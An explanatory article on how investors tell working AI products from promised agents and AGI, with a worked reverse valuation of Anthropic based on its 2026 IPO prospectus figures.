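# How investors and forecasters weigh today's AI products against future capabilities

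## Products on sale, agents in development and dated forecasts

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies raise money on the strength of the products they already sell and the far more capable systems they say they are building. A share's price covers both, so investors have to judge how much of it present sales justify and how much depends on capabilities that may arrive late or not at all. Forecasters put dates and probabilities on those capabilities but do not estimate what the companies are worth.

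Investors and forecasters both run into trouble over what terms mean, especially "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Two essays from Sequoia Capital, a long-established American venture capital firm (one that invests institutions' money in young companies), show how serious the problem can be.

### Two essays from one firm

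In December 2025 David Cahn, in *AI in 2026*, predicted a year of both delays and fast adoption. He expected data centres to be delayed because their suppliers had not expanded in step with demand. The chip maker TSMC had raised its revenue by 50% since 2022 but its capital spending by only 10%, and generators, cooling units and skilled labour could become bottlenecks too. He also expected AGI to arrive later than previously forecast, in "the 2030s, at earliest". 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* also describes this shift to later dates. Cahn still expected sales to grow quickly. The best AI start-ups of 2025 had gone from nothing to $100 million in revenue, and he predicted that a group of start-ups would reach $1 billion.

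A month later, Sequoia Capital published *2026: This is AGI*, by Pat Grady and Sonya Huang. They defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and wrote that it had already arrived, and that long-horizon agents (software that keeps working towards a goal through many steps) "are functionally AGI". They split the ability into knowledge, which a model gets from its initial training; reasoning, which it gets from extra computing time while it answers; and iteration, the capacity to try something, fail and try again. They dated knowledge to ChatGPT in 2022, reasoning to OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, and iteration to coding agents around the end of 2025.

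Grady and Huang's main example is a founder who asks an agent to find someone to run developer relations. The agent searches LinkedIn, finds that job titles reveal little, turns to conference talks on YouTube, checks the speakers' Twitter activity, looks for people who have recently been posting less, and drafts an email to a single candidate. The run takes 31 minutes. They do not report how often such runs succeed, and they concede that agents still hallucinate, lose context and sometimes confidently pursue the wrong approach.

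Much of the disagreement between the essays comes from how they use the term AGI. An agent that can run recruiting searches but botches some of them passes the test of figuring things out, yet falls well short of matching people across most intellectual work. Cahn never defines AGI, so readers have to infer his meaning from remarks such as his mention of a future threshold "where AI radically transforms the economy". If he meant roughly that, both essays could be correct about the state of AI in January 2026.

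Even with the changed definition, some disagreement remains. Grady and Huang expect agents to improve quickly, partly because they extrapolate a trend in the length of task that agents can finish, whereas Cahn thinks that people waiting for a sudden takeoff will be disappointed. Cahn cites an interview with the programmer Andrej Karpathy as one sign of a new consensus that AGI will arrive later. Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 but reversed himself two months later, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. His reversal weakens this piece of Cahn's evidence, although it concerned the usefulness of agents rather than the date of AGI.

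The two essays hardly differ on what customers would buy, and both forecast fast growth in AI sales in 2026. At a Sequoia event that April, summarised in Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026*, Grady urged founders to exploit the gap between what models could do and what the largest American companies had put to use. Cahn had made a compatible point, writing that big enterprises were struggling to install AI by themselves. An investor could therefore have funded much the same start-ups under either view of AGI. Both views were of little use to forecasters, because neither essay names a test that would settle whether AGI had arrived.

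### Four working terms

Fixed meanings avoid some of this confusion:

- A narrow product is an AI product that a company sells for a defined task and whose value does not depend on a capability still to come. Software that turns a recorded meeting into a transcript is one.
- An agent is an AI system that takes a goal and carries out many steps towards it with little human direction, like the recruiting agent above.
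- AGI, unless a particular author defines it otherwise, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. An example would be one system that could take over from a company's lawyer, accountant and engineer and do each job as well as they did.
- A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated capability arrives. Someone might give AGI a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 50% by 2034 and 80% by 2050 (invented figures). The median of that timeline is 2034.

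By this standard, Cahn's "2030s, at earliest" is only a lower bound on the date, since it rules out the years before 2030 without giving probabilities for later ones.

Some AI agents that were recently only promised are now on sale, and coding is the clearest case. In 2024 programmers could already buy AI help, though the business was small. The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025) reports that annualised revenue at Cursor, an AI code editor, rose tenfold from November 2024 to $500 million by June 2025, which implies a starting figure of about $50 million. Agents that could complete a programming job were still mostly a promise in 2024. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made its coding agent, Claude Code, widely available only in May 2025.

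Claude Code's annualized revenue exceeded $200 million by July 2025. It passed $1 billion about six months after the product's release, according to vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code*, and $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's total annualized revenue at that time at $14 billion, so Claude Code accounted for nearly a fifth. Coding's total share was larger, because the makers of other coding tools, such as Cursor, also pay to use Anthropic's models. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17 billion, much of it from customers who used its models for coding, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*.

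In 2024, anyone valuing Anthropic had to forecast revenue that by 2026 appeared in its accounts. A coding agent that customers pay for today, for work it can already do, therefore counts as a product when an investor values it. The classification depends on whether the valuation relies on something that does not yet exist, and it needs a date because this can change.

### What the money terms mean

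People usually infer a company's valuation, the price of the whole, from the price of a small part. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, according to Futurum Group figures. A post-money valuation includes the new cash, so the pre-money valuation, the value before the investment, was $900 billion. If all the money bought new shares, the new investors received 65/965 of the company, or 6.7%.

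The round diluted shareholders who didn't buy into it, shrinking a 1% stake to about 0.93%. The stake was still worth about $9 billion on paper, because the company was valued at $900 billion before the round and $965 billion after it. Dilution hurts shareholders when a company sells new shares too cheaply or spends the proceeds on things that add less value than they cost. Some dilution can also come later, as employees exercise stock options and receive restricted shares. When Anthropic's shares first traded on the stock market, in November 2026, the closing price valued the company at about $1.27 trillion on the shares then outstanding and about $1.75 trillion "fully diluted", a count that includes those employee shares, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). If all the additional shares were issued, an owner of 1% of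 the outstanding shares would hold about 0.73%.

Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies its monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the two, according to Willison (2026), who quotes a Reuters Breakingviews column citing an unnamed source. A company with $3 billion of usage-based sales in 28 days and $500 million of subscription income in a month would report $39 billion plus $6 billion, or $45 billion.

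A company's run-rate may never appear as revenue in a year's accounts. Anthropic ended 2025 at a run-rate of $9 billion, but its revenue for that year was $4.6 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. There was a similar gap in 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which multiplied by four is about $68 billion a year. Revenue over the previous twelve months was about $35 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Both numbers are accurate, but the larger one depends on customers continuing to buy at the latest pace.

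The required return is the yearly gain an investor demands, and investors use it to convert future money into present value. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall et al., 2019) found an average required return of 31% a year among the venture firms it surveyed. At that rate, $100 due in five years is worth $26 today (100 divided by 1.31 to the fifth power), and $100 due in ten years is worth less than $7. A five-year delay therefore removes about three quarters of a payoff's present value, which is the main reason an investor should care about timelines.

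The survey suggests that the 31% may be the return early-stage investors want if a company succeeds, which would mean the figure already allows for the many that fail. The same firms told their own backers to expect about 24% after fees. They also reported that fewer than 30% of their companies met their projections.

### Who decides what, and by when

A venture fund decides which companies to back, at what price and for how large a stake. It also has to return money to its investors, and funds typically last ten years, with up to three years of extensions, according to Gompers and Gornall. Their survey also suggests that long-range forecasts play a modest part in investment decisions. One firm in five didn't forecast a company's cash flows, and those that did mostly looked three or four years ahead. About half set the valuation from the amount they planned to invest and the stake they wanted.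 Paying $10 million for 20%, for example, values a company at $50 million. The survey predates the current AI boom, and practice may have changed, but a fund that works this way has no step that would use a forecast date in the 2030s.

Sequoia is an exception. Axios' *Scoop* (2021) reported that in October 2021 it moved its American and European investments into a single open-ended fund. In *The Sequoia Capital Fund*, Roelof Botha called the ten-year fund cycle obsolete and gave the example of the payments company Square, which was worth $2.9 billion when it listed in 2015 and $86 billion five years later. A fund forced to distribute its shares to its investors at the listing would have missed that gain. The venture funds under Sequoia's open-ended fund still have fixed lives, but the firm behind both AGI essays can wait longer than most of its competitors.

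A shareholder in a listed company can usually sell tomorrow, and so has to think about what the next buyer will pay. This is very different from judging the technology, as Anthropic's first day of trading shows. Gulf News reported that the company sold shares at $83, and that they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. Someone who bought at the offer price was up 17% by the close, while someone who bought at the open was down 13%, though both may have held the same views on AGI. Some shareholders have to wait to sell, since existing owners often agree not to sell for a time. The National reported that Anthropic's locked-up shares would become available for sale in stages.

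A forecaster gives a probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date, and is scored only on that probability and the outcome. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, a forecaster who gave it 80% scores 0.04, and one who gave it 20% scores 0.64. Share prices on the day of the forecast do not affect either score.

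An investor can therefore lose money on a correct forecast. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that a company will build a certain system within ten years and be worth $100 billion when it does. An investor who believes the forecast buys 1% of the company for $600 million, at a valuation of $60 billion. The company then doubles its number of shares to pay for the work, which cuts the stake to 0.5%. When the system is built, the stake is worth $500 million, $100 million less than the investor paid. A fund nearing the end of its life could lose more if it had to sell before the system was built.

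An investment can also make money when the forecast behind it fails. The Decoder put Anthropic's valuation at $58 billion in March 2025. A hypothetical investor might have bought shares that month only because they were convinced that AI would match people across most intellectual work before the end of the year. That forecast failed, but by November 2026 the company's fully diluted valuation was about 30 times higher. The investor's own gain would have been smaller, because Anthropic had issued many new shares since. Customers paying for coding help accounted for a good part of the revenue behind the higher valuation.

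To keep the two questions apart, an investor first sorts what a company offers into working products and promised capabilities. The investor then values the products on their sales and forecasts the capabilities, correcting for past errors and hype. It makes sense to price the unbuilt system and compare the result with what markets already imply only after these steps.

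## How to tell a working product from a promised agent

An agent that fails two times in three can still give a perfect demonstration. Before valuing anything, an investor therefore has to find out what the software does for the people who pay for it, which comes down to five questions:

- Do customers use the product in their daily work, or only in a pilot (a limited trial)?
- Do they pay for access or for finished work?
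- How often does a person have to step in?
- How many errors can the task bear?
- Would a better general-purpose model strengthen the product or replace it?

### Use and payment

"It's so easy to build compelling demos these days," Bryan Hale of Anthos Capital said in Snowflake's *Startup 2026* (2026), for which the data company interviewed eight venture investors. Harsha Kapre, who heads Snowflake's venture arm, drew on those interviews in *From Hype To Outcomes*, a guest article for Crunchbase News. He wrote that demos had lost much of their value as a signal and that investors now wanted to see measurable productivity gains, early revenue and customers running agents in production (in live use). Kapre has a stake in the market he describes, but investors at other firms gave Quartz similar answers about what they would back in 2026. Guru Chahal of Lightspeed Venture Partners said money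 was going to companies that help customers get from a proof of concept to production. Mikael Johnsson of Oxx wanted a proven return in production, from customers who were committing to one vendor instead of running several in parallel. His test is harder to pass because a customer trying three vendors pays all three and may soon drop two.

A long pilot is weak evidence that the customer is happy. Gartner surveyed 2,002 chief information officers and technology executives between May and July 2026. According to IT-Online's *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (2026), only 31% had guidelines for deciding when a pilot should not move to production, and only 17% had guidelines for abandoning low-value AI already in production. Some tools probably survive because nobody is responsible for ending them. Better evidence includes usage logs, renewals at full price, and products or services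 the customer stopped paying for after adopting the tool.

Investors should also check what a failure statistic measures. ITPro's *It's make-or-break for AI agents in 2026* cites a 2025 MIT study for the claim that 95% of generative AI projects fail to reach production. PitchBook's *Clash of the Titans* (2026) reports that 95% of pilots fail to accelerate revenue. These failures differ, because a tool can reach production and cut costs without increasing sales.

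Contracts and invoices show what the customer is paying for. If a customer pays for each complaint an agent resolves, the seller bears the cost of failures, and the invoices record how often the product works. This holds only if the customer decides what counts as resolved. Access fees are less informative, because a company can pay for 1,000 seats when only 50 people use them.

Gartner analyst Anushree Verma said in ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* that general assistants sold by the seat do not lead to a tangible financial return, whereas tools built for a specific workflow do. A company can time a compliance review before and after buying a tool, but it will struggle to measure the gain from slightly faster emails. Even so, companies may keep paying for the assistants. They increasingly treat chatbots as a necessary cost, like office software, according to McKinsey's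 yearly survey report, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). A product sold by the seat can therefore be a sound business, as long as people use it and their employers renew.

### Human help

Gartner (2026) sorts agents into four levels of autonomy. "Observe" agents only read data and report to the user. "Advise" agents draft or recommend, and a person carries out every action. Agents at the third level act only after a person approves each action. Fully autonomous agents act within set limits, and people review the exceptions. An investor should ask at which level each customer runs the product, since a company can advertise autonomy while its customers approve every step.

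An agent that needs human approval can still be a working product. Kapre argues that human review is often the reason customers trust agents at all, and Carl Fritjofsson of Creandum told Snowflake that he expects it to dominate for the next few years. But human review costs money. Suppose a company charges $3 to process an insurance claim and spends $0.50 on computing, and each claim that needs help takes six minutes of a worker's time, which costs $3 at $30 an hour. The company keeps $1.60 per claim if 30% of claims need help, but only 10 cents if 80% do. The customer might not notice the difference, so an investor has to ask for the intervention records and the payroll.

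OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a figure of this kind for the coding agents that the company's own researchers use. In the six months before it was published in September, more than half of the successful tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Because the figure covers only successes, the share of all such tasks that agents completed alone was lower still. At a hypothetical 70% success rate, for example, they would have completed less than 35% unaided. The figure also counts a one-line correction the same as an hour-long rescue.

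The researchers still found the agents worth using. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. This is weaker evidence than the same use by paying customers, because the researchers don't pay the bill, but it shows that an agent doesn't have to work alone to be useful.

### Errors over many steps

The acceptable error rate for a task depends on how much harm a mistake does and how easily someone can catch it. A clumsy sentence in a draft wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, but a company may never recover a payment sent to the wrong account. Shravan Narayen of IVP told Snowflake that companies adopt agents more slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. One exception is legal departments, which Tim Tully of Menlo Ventures had expected to be the slowest buyers of AI but found to be among the fastest,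 perhaps because a lawyer reads the draft before anyone relies on it.

Long tasks leave more room for error. Sumangal Vinjamuri of Blume Ventures thought that an agent could handle a five-minute call perfectly but was unsure about an hour-long conversation, because errors compound. If each step independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *pⁿ*.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
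|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would finish a 20-step job without a mistake only 36% of the time. To finish 80% of such jobs without a mistake, it would have to get about 98.9% of its steps right (the twentieth root of 0.8), which means cutting its error rate per step from 5% to about 1.1%.

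The calculation can also make an agent look much worse than it is, because agents can notice and fix their own errors. If an agent gets 5% of its steps wrong but fixes four out of five of those mistakes, only 1% of its steps leave an error behind, and its chance of finishing the 20-step job rises from 36% to 82%. How much an agent can fix depends on the task. A coding agent can run a program's tests and see that something has broken, but an agent that emails the wrong customer may get no sign of the mistake and cannot take the email back.

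Assuming that steps fail independently is also a strong assumption. An agent might handle 19 jobs out of 20 flawlessly and get every step of the twentieth wrong because it misunderstood the request. It would still get 95% of its steps right, but it would complete 95% of its jobs, not 36%. Repeated attempts can also help. Three independent tries at a job with a 36% success rate give about a 74% chance that at least one works, although the buyer then needs an easy way to tell which one.

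An investor learns more from the share of whole jobs an agent completes on a customer's real work than from how well it does on single steps. Forecasters take a similar approach when they measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 50% or 80% of the time.

### What the next model would do

Most AI start-ups build on models rented from a few large developers, which keep improving them. Guy Fighel of Hetz Ventures told Snowflake that investors were coming to favour start-ups that would grow if the big models advanced. Two hypothetical start-ups that review contracts show the difference. One has written good instructions for a rented model, and the next version of a general chatbot may do the job without those instructions. The other has connected the model to each client's past contracts and approval system, so a better model improves its reviews at little cost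 to the company.

The quickest test is to give the newest general model the same jobs as the product, without the start-up's software, and compare the results. The investor can also check whether customers used the product less after the last big model release. If they did, the model was probably replacing it.

PitchBook argues that the models are becoming commodities and that lasting value will come from proprietary data and from automating whole workflows. Several of Snowflake's investors agree, although Snowflake sells data software and so has an obvious reason to publish that view. Chahal told Quartz that look-alike applications built on other companies' models had fallen out of favour. But nearly every young company would fail a strict version of this test. Hale said most AI applications start with no real defence against competitors and build one as they grow.

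Customers can replace a product too. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. Fritjofsson fears that a large, established supplier with 80% of a start-up's solution may still win, because it already has the customers and their trust.

### What surveys can add

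To help judge how common one company's results are, an investor can use figures from Tinkoff and colleagues, the most detailed recent ones available. They surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries online between 4 May and 8 June 2026 and weighted the answers by each country's share of world output. Among the 595 respondents at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

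The survey question defined agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow" and asked about each business function separately. An organisation therefore counted towards the 40% if it was scaling agents in just one function. At most 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single function. Some respondents may also have misapplied the definition and counted ordinary automation that a vendor had labelled an agent.

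Although use has widened, only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, compared with 39% in the survey's 2025 edition (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). The question covered all AI, so the answers don't show whether agents pay for themselves, and some organisations will have started using agents too recently to see a result.

Surveys with stricter questions get lower numbers. In Gartner's survey of technology executives, 13% reported significant or transformational value from AI. In another survey, reported in ITPro's *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’*, 3% of organisations had achieved the cost savings they wanted through productivity gains. The samples differ, but the wording probably explains much of the spread between 37% and 3%, and a start-up can easily pick the number that suits its pitch.

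Gartner (2025) also made one of the most quoted forecasts about agents, that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls. The press release cites a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, in which 19% said their organisations had invested significantly in agents, 42% conservatively and 8% not at all, while the rest were waiting or unsure. These figures don't measure cancellations, so the forecast rests on the judgement of Gartner's analysts.

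The forecast has more than a year left to run. Verma, who presented it, said in 2026 that companies' interest in moving agents into production was accelerating, but that deployments without tangible value would be difficult to sustain. Journalists were still citing the forecast in October 2026. Exame's *40% das empresas podem desativar agentes de IA até 2027* (2026) distinguishes it from a newer Gartner forecast with a similar number. The newer forecast, from May 2026, is that 40% of *enterprises* will demote or shut down autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance failures, and a company that shuts down one agent out of fifty would count.

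Even an accurate forecast of cancellations would be a poor guide to how many projects fail. Gartner puts the success rate of AI use cases at about one in five. If agent projects succeeded at the same rate, cancelling 40% of them would leave about half of the unsuccessful ones running.

### Relabelled software and hidden workers

Gartner uses the term "agent washing" for rebranding chatbots, assistants and older automation tools as agents. In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents really did. Its press release doesn't include a list of the 130 or the criteria used to identify them, so investors can't use the estimate to judge a particular company. But the estimate fits what some investors report. Fighel, for example, told Snowflake that at least half the time, people who talk about agents just mean automation and workflows.

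Tully likes to ask founders, "What is an agent anyway?" Investors can test whether a product is one by changing the task halfway through. Software that follows a fixed script will stop or carry on regardless, while an agent should look for another way to complete it. Investors would be wrong to pay extra for abilities that scripted software sold as an agent lacks, but such software may still be a good narrow product, and for routine work a script can be cheaper and more predictable than an agent.

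Some companies have gone further and claimed AI capabilities they did not have. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. According to the SEC, Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' data to pick investments, when it could not do so, and Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. Neither company was selling an agent, but the cases established that the SEC would treat false claims about AI like other false claims to clients.

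Nate, a shopping app, is closer to the problem that buyers of agents face. It claimed to use AI to complete online purchases with a single tap. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors who had put in $40 million, according to CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI allegedly defrauded*. According to the indictment, quoted by GMA Network, hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines completed purchases by hand. PhilSTAR Life reported that prosecutors put the app's actual automation rate at "effectively zero percent". No court had tested these allegations when prosecutors announced them.

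If the account is right, several ordinary checks would have missed the deception. Customers were using the app, and the purchases went through. The company had bought AI technology and hired data scientists, so a visitor would have found real engineers at work. Investors lacked the record of how often people stepped in. Prosecutors say Saniger withheld the automation figures, calling them a trade secret. An investor given that answer can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement, and should decline to invest if the founder still refuses.

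### Dismissing an agent too early

Investors can also lose money by being too sceptical. In December 2024 Leigh Marie Braswell, a partner at the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, said at a conference that AI agents "don't work", and other investors there were also sceptical (Mathews, 2024, *Why Kleiner Perkins’s Leigh Marie Braswell says AI agents ‘don’t work’*). Five months later Anthropic put Claude Code on general sale, and within a year its annualised revenue was in the billions. Braswell may well have been right about the agents she could test in 2024, but her verdict did not stay true for long.

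In June 2025, Verma said that most agentic AI offerings lacked significant value and that current models were not mature enough to pursue complex business goals on their own. That may have been true of most vendors, but venture funds make much of their money from a few exceptions, and Claude Code was already on sale by then.

An investor who insisted on full autonomy would also have rated coding agents poorly. Customers mostly pay for access and usage rather than finished programs, and OpenAI's figures suggest that people step in often. The agents succeeded anyway, partly because programmers can test code before relying on it and partly because each better model made the agents more useful. By mid-2026, 31% of the large organisations in McKinsey's survey were scaling them.

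Sceptical evidence can go out of date as quickly as sales claims. ITPro's 2026 column on agents quotes Karpathy's "slop" remark but leaves out his later reversal. It also repeats Gartner's June 2025 figure of 130 vendors as though it were current, and misreports it as 130 products. An investor who turns down an agent should record which model it ran on and which jobs it failed, then test those jobs again when a better model comes out.

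But coding is an unusually favourable case. Hale told Snowflake that only a handful of uses had "really hit big" and that, by and large, nobody had worked out how to apply AI elsewhere. A founder who compares a new agent to Claude Code should be able to explain how the new agent will detect its own mistakes.

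## Valuing a company on the products it sells now

After establishing that a product works, an investor has to value the business that sells it. When the company's shares already have a price, it is often easier to work backwards from that price and calculate how much the company would have to sell, and at what profit, for a buyer to earn an acceptable return. This is called a reverse valuation. It lets the investor ask whether the company's products could bring in a particular sum, which is more specific than asking whether the company is too expensive.

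Anthropic is a good test case because it sells products that customers already use heavily, and because it had to disclose its finances before its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. It filed a prospectus on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November.

### What the accounts show

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from about $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Its largest cost is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train its models and run them for customers.

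| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7bn | $3.3bn | 71 cents | –$1.7bn |
| April to June | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | 48 cents | +$1.0bn |
| July to September | $17.0bn | about $10bn | about 59 cents | –$0.6bn |

The revenue and operating results come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The compute costs for the second and third quarters come from UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). The first-quarter figures are the first-half figures minus the second-quarter figures.

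Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Customers used the models more, but price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue growth. Anthropic attributed its operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term deals, which cost much more than its multi-year contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

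The operating margin for the quarter (the operating result as a share of revenue) was minus 3%. Anthropic also publishes an "adjusted" margin, which excludes donation charges and the shares it gives employees as pay. That margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. Investors have a reason to count share-based pay as an expense, because it dilutes existing owners. Excluding only the donation charge gives a margin of about 8%.

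According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, Anthropic's run-rate was $71 billion at the end of September, already about twice its revenue over the previous twelve months, and rose to $81 billion a month later. If sales held October's pace for a whole quarter, Anthropic would book about $20 billion, 19% more than in the third quarter.

Most of Anthropic's first-half net loss of $80.7 billion came from an accounting adjustment rather than from its operations. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of it to the revaluation of convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares, and similar instruments. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the loan for 100 million shares, worth $10 each. If the shares rise to $30, the note is worth $3 billion, and the company has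 to record the extra $2 billion as a loss even though it hasn't paid anyone. Anthropic's losses of this kind grew because its valuation rose, and they reached $94.3 billion for the nine months to September, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

Convertible notes dilute other shareholders, since the lenders end up owning part of the company. If a valuation already includes the lenders' future shares, subtracting the loss as well would count the dilution twice.

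### Who the revenue comes from

Anthropic depends less on its largest customers than it did in 2025, when two of them each accounted for 12% of revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10%, and the top five together accounted for about 25%, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026).

Anthropic depends more on distributors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell its models to their own cloud customers, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that these sales made up 48% of first-half revenue, up from 11% in 2023. Fees to resellers and other partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, an increase equal to about a sixth of first-half revenue. The three cloud companies also own shares in Anthropic, supply its compute and sell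 competing models.

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, according to Financial Express, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Many of them spent little at first, so the figure should fall as their spending grows.

Some of Anthropic's revenue may not last. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). These customers probably include other AI developers training their own models on Claude's answers, and Anthropic is trying to stop them.

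### Why the compute totals differ

Reports of how much Anthropic has promised to spend, nearly all of it on compute, range from about $800 billion to $901 billion. The lower figure comes from journalists, who added up the contracts described in the October prospectus because it left the total blank. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, cites a New York Times count of up to $807 billion. That count includes deals that Anthropic can cancel, such as a lease of computing power from SpaceX that it can end from 2027 with 90 days' notice.

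Anthropic itself put its total computing commitments at $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November, including contracts it had signed since the end of September. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that an older figure of $518 billion came from a confidential draft and covered only a decade.

Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in compute commitments, only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest spread from 2031 to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Some of it may never fall due, because $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total of $895.4 billion was subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*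 (2026).

The schedule still leaves Anthropic at risk if its sales grow more slowly than expected, and many of its customers can leave at any time. After the first year, the commitments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. If Anthropic's sales grew by 20% a year from their third-quarter pace, they would not reach that level until the autumn of 2029. Until then, scheduled compute payments would exceed revenue unless Anthropic could cancel or postpone some of them.

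Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. If its forecasts are well calibrated, sales should fall short of that plan about one time in ten. Slow sales could also make borrowing more expensive. Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to the chip maker Broadcom at 9% interest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). If Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 15% below the market price, which would further dilute existing shareholders while the business was doing badly.

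### Working backwards from the price

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and the company's value at that price depends on which share count an investor uses. About 13.1 billion shares were due to be outstanding after the offering, which makes the company worth about $1.09 trillion. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range* relays CNBC's fully diluted valuation of $1.405 trillion at $78 a share, which implies about 18 billion shares, or $1.5 trillion at $83. The larger count suits an investor who plans to hold for five years, because employees should have received most of their shares by then. That count is open to argument, because adding only the options and restricted shares that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) lists from the filing to the 13.1 billion gives 15.9 billion.

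Starting from $1.5 trillion, the calculation has five steps:

1. Third-quarter revenue times four is about $68 billion, so the price is about 22 times sales. (An earlier third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion gives almost the same multiple.)
2. A buyer who wants 12% a year for five years needs the company's value to rise by a factor of 1.12⁵, or 1.76, to about $2.64 trillion.
3. If investors then pay 25 times yearly earnings, Anthropic must earn about $106 billion a year.
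4. If it keeps 25% of revenue as net profit, it needs about $423 billion of revenue.
5. Getting from $68 billion to $423 billion in five years takes growth of about 44% a year.

The share price and the quarter's revenue are known. The 12% return, the five years, the earnings multiple and the profit margin are assumptions, and small changes to them matter. This table shows the yearly growth Anthropic would need under other margins and multiples, with the return still at 12%:

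| Net margin | 20 times earnings | 25 times earnings | 30 times earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 67% | 60% | 54% |
| 25% | 51% | 44% | 39% |
| 35% | 41% | 35% | 30% |

The calculation also assumes that Anthropic issues no shares beyond the 18 billion. If the number of shares grew by 2% a year, the company would have to be worth $2.92 trillion for each share to earn the same return, and the revenue target would rise to about $467 billion.

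The 25% net margin looks hard to reach. PitchBook (2026) estimated from compute data that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was about 44% in the second quarter. To earn a 25% net margin at that gross margin, Anthropic would have to hold all its other costs, including research, sales and taxes, to 19% of revenue.

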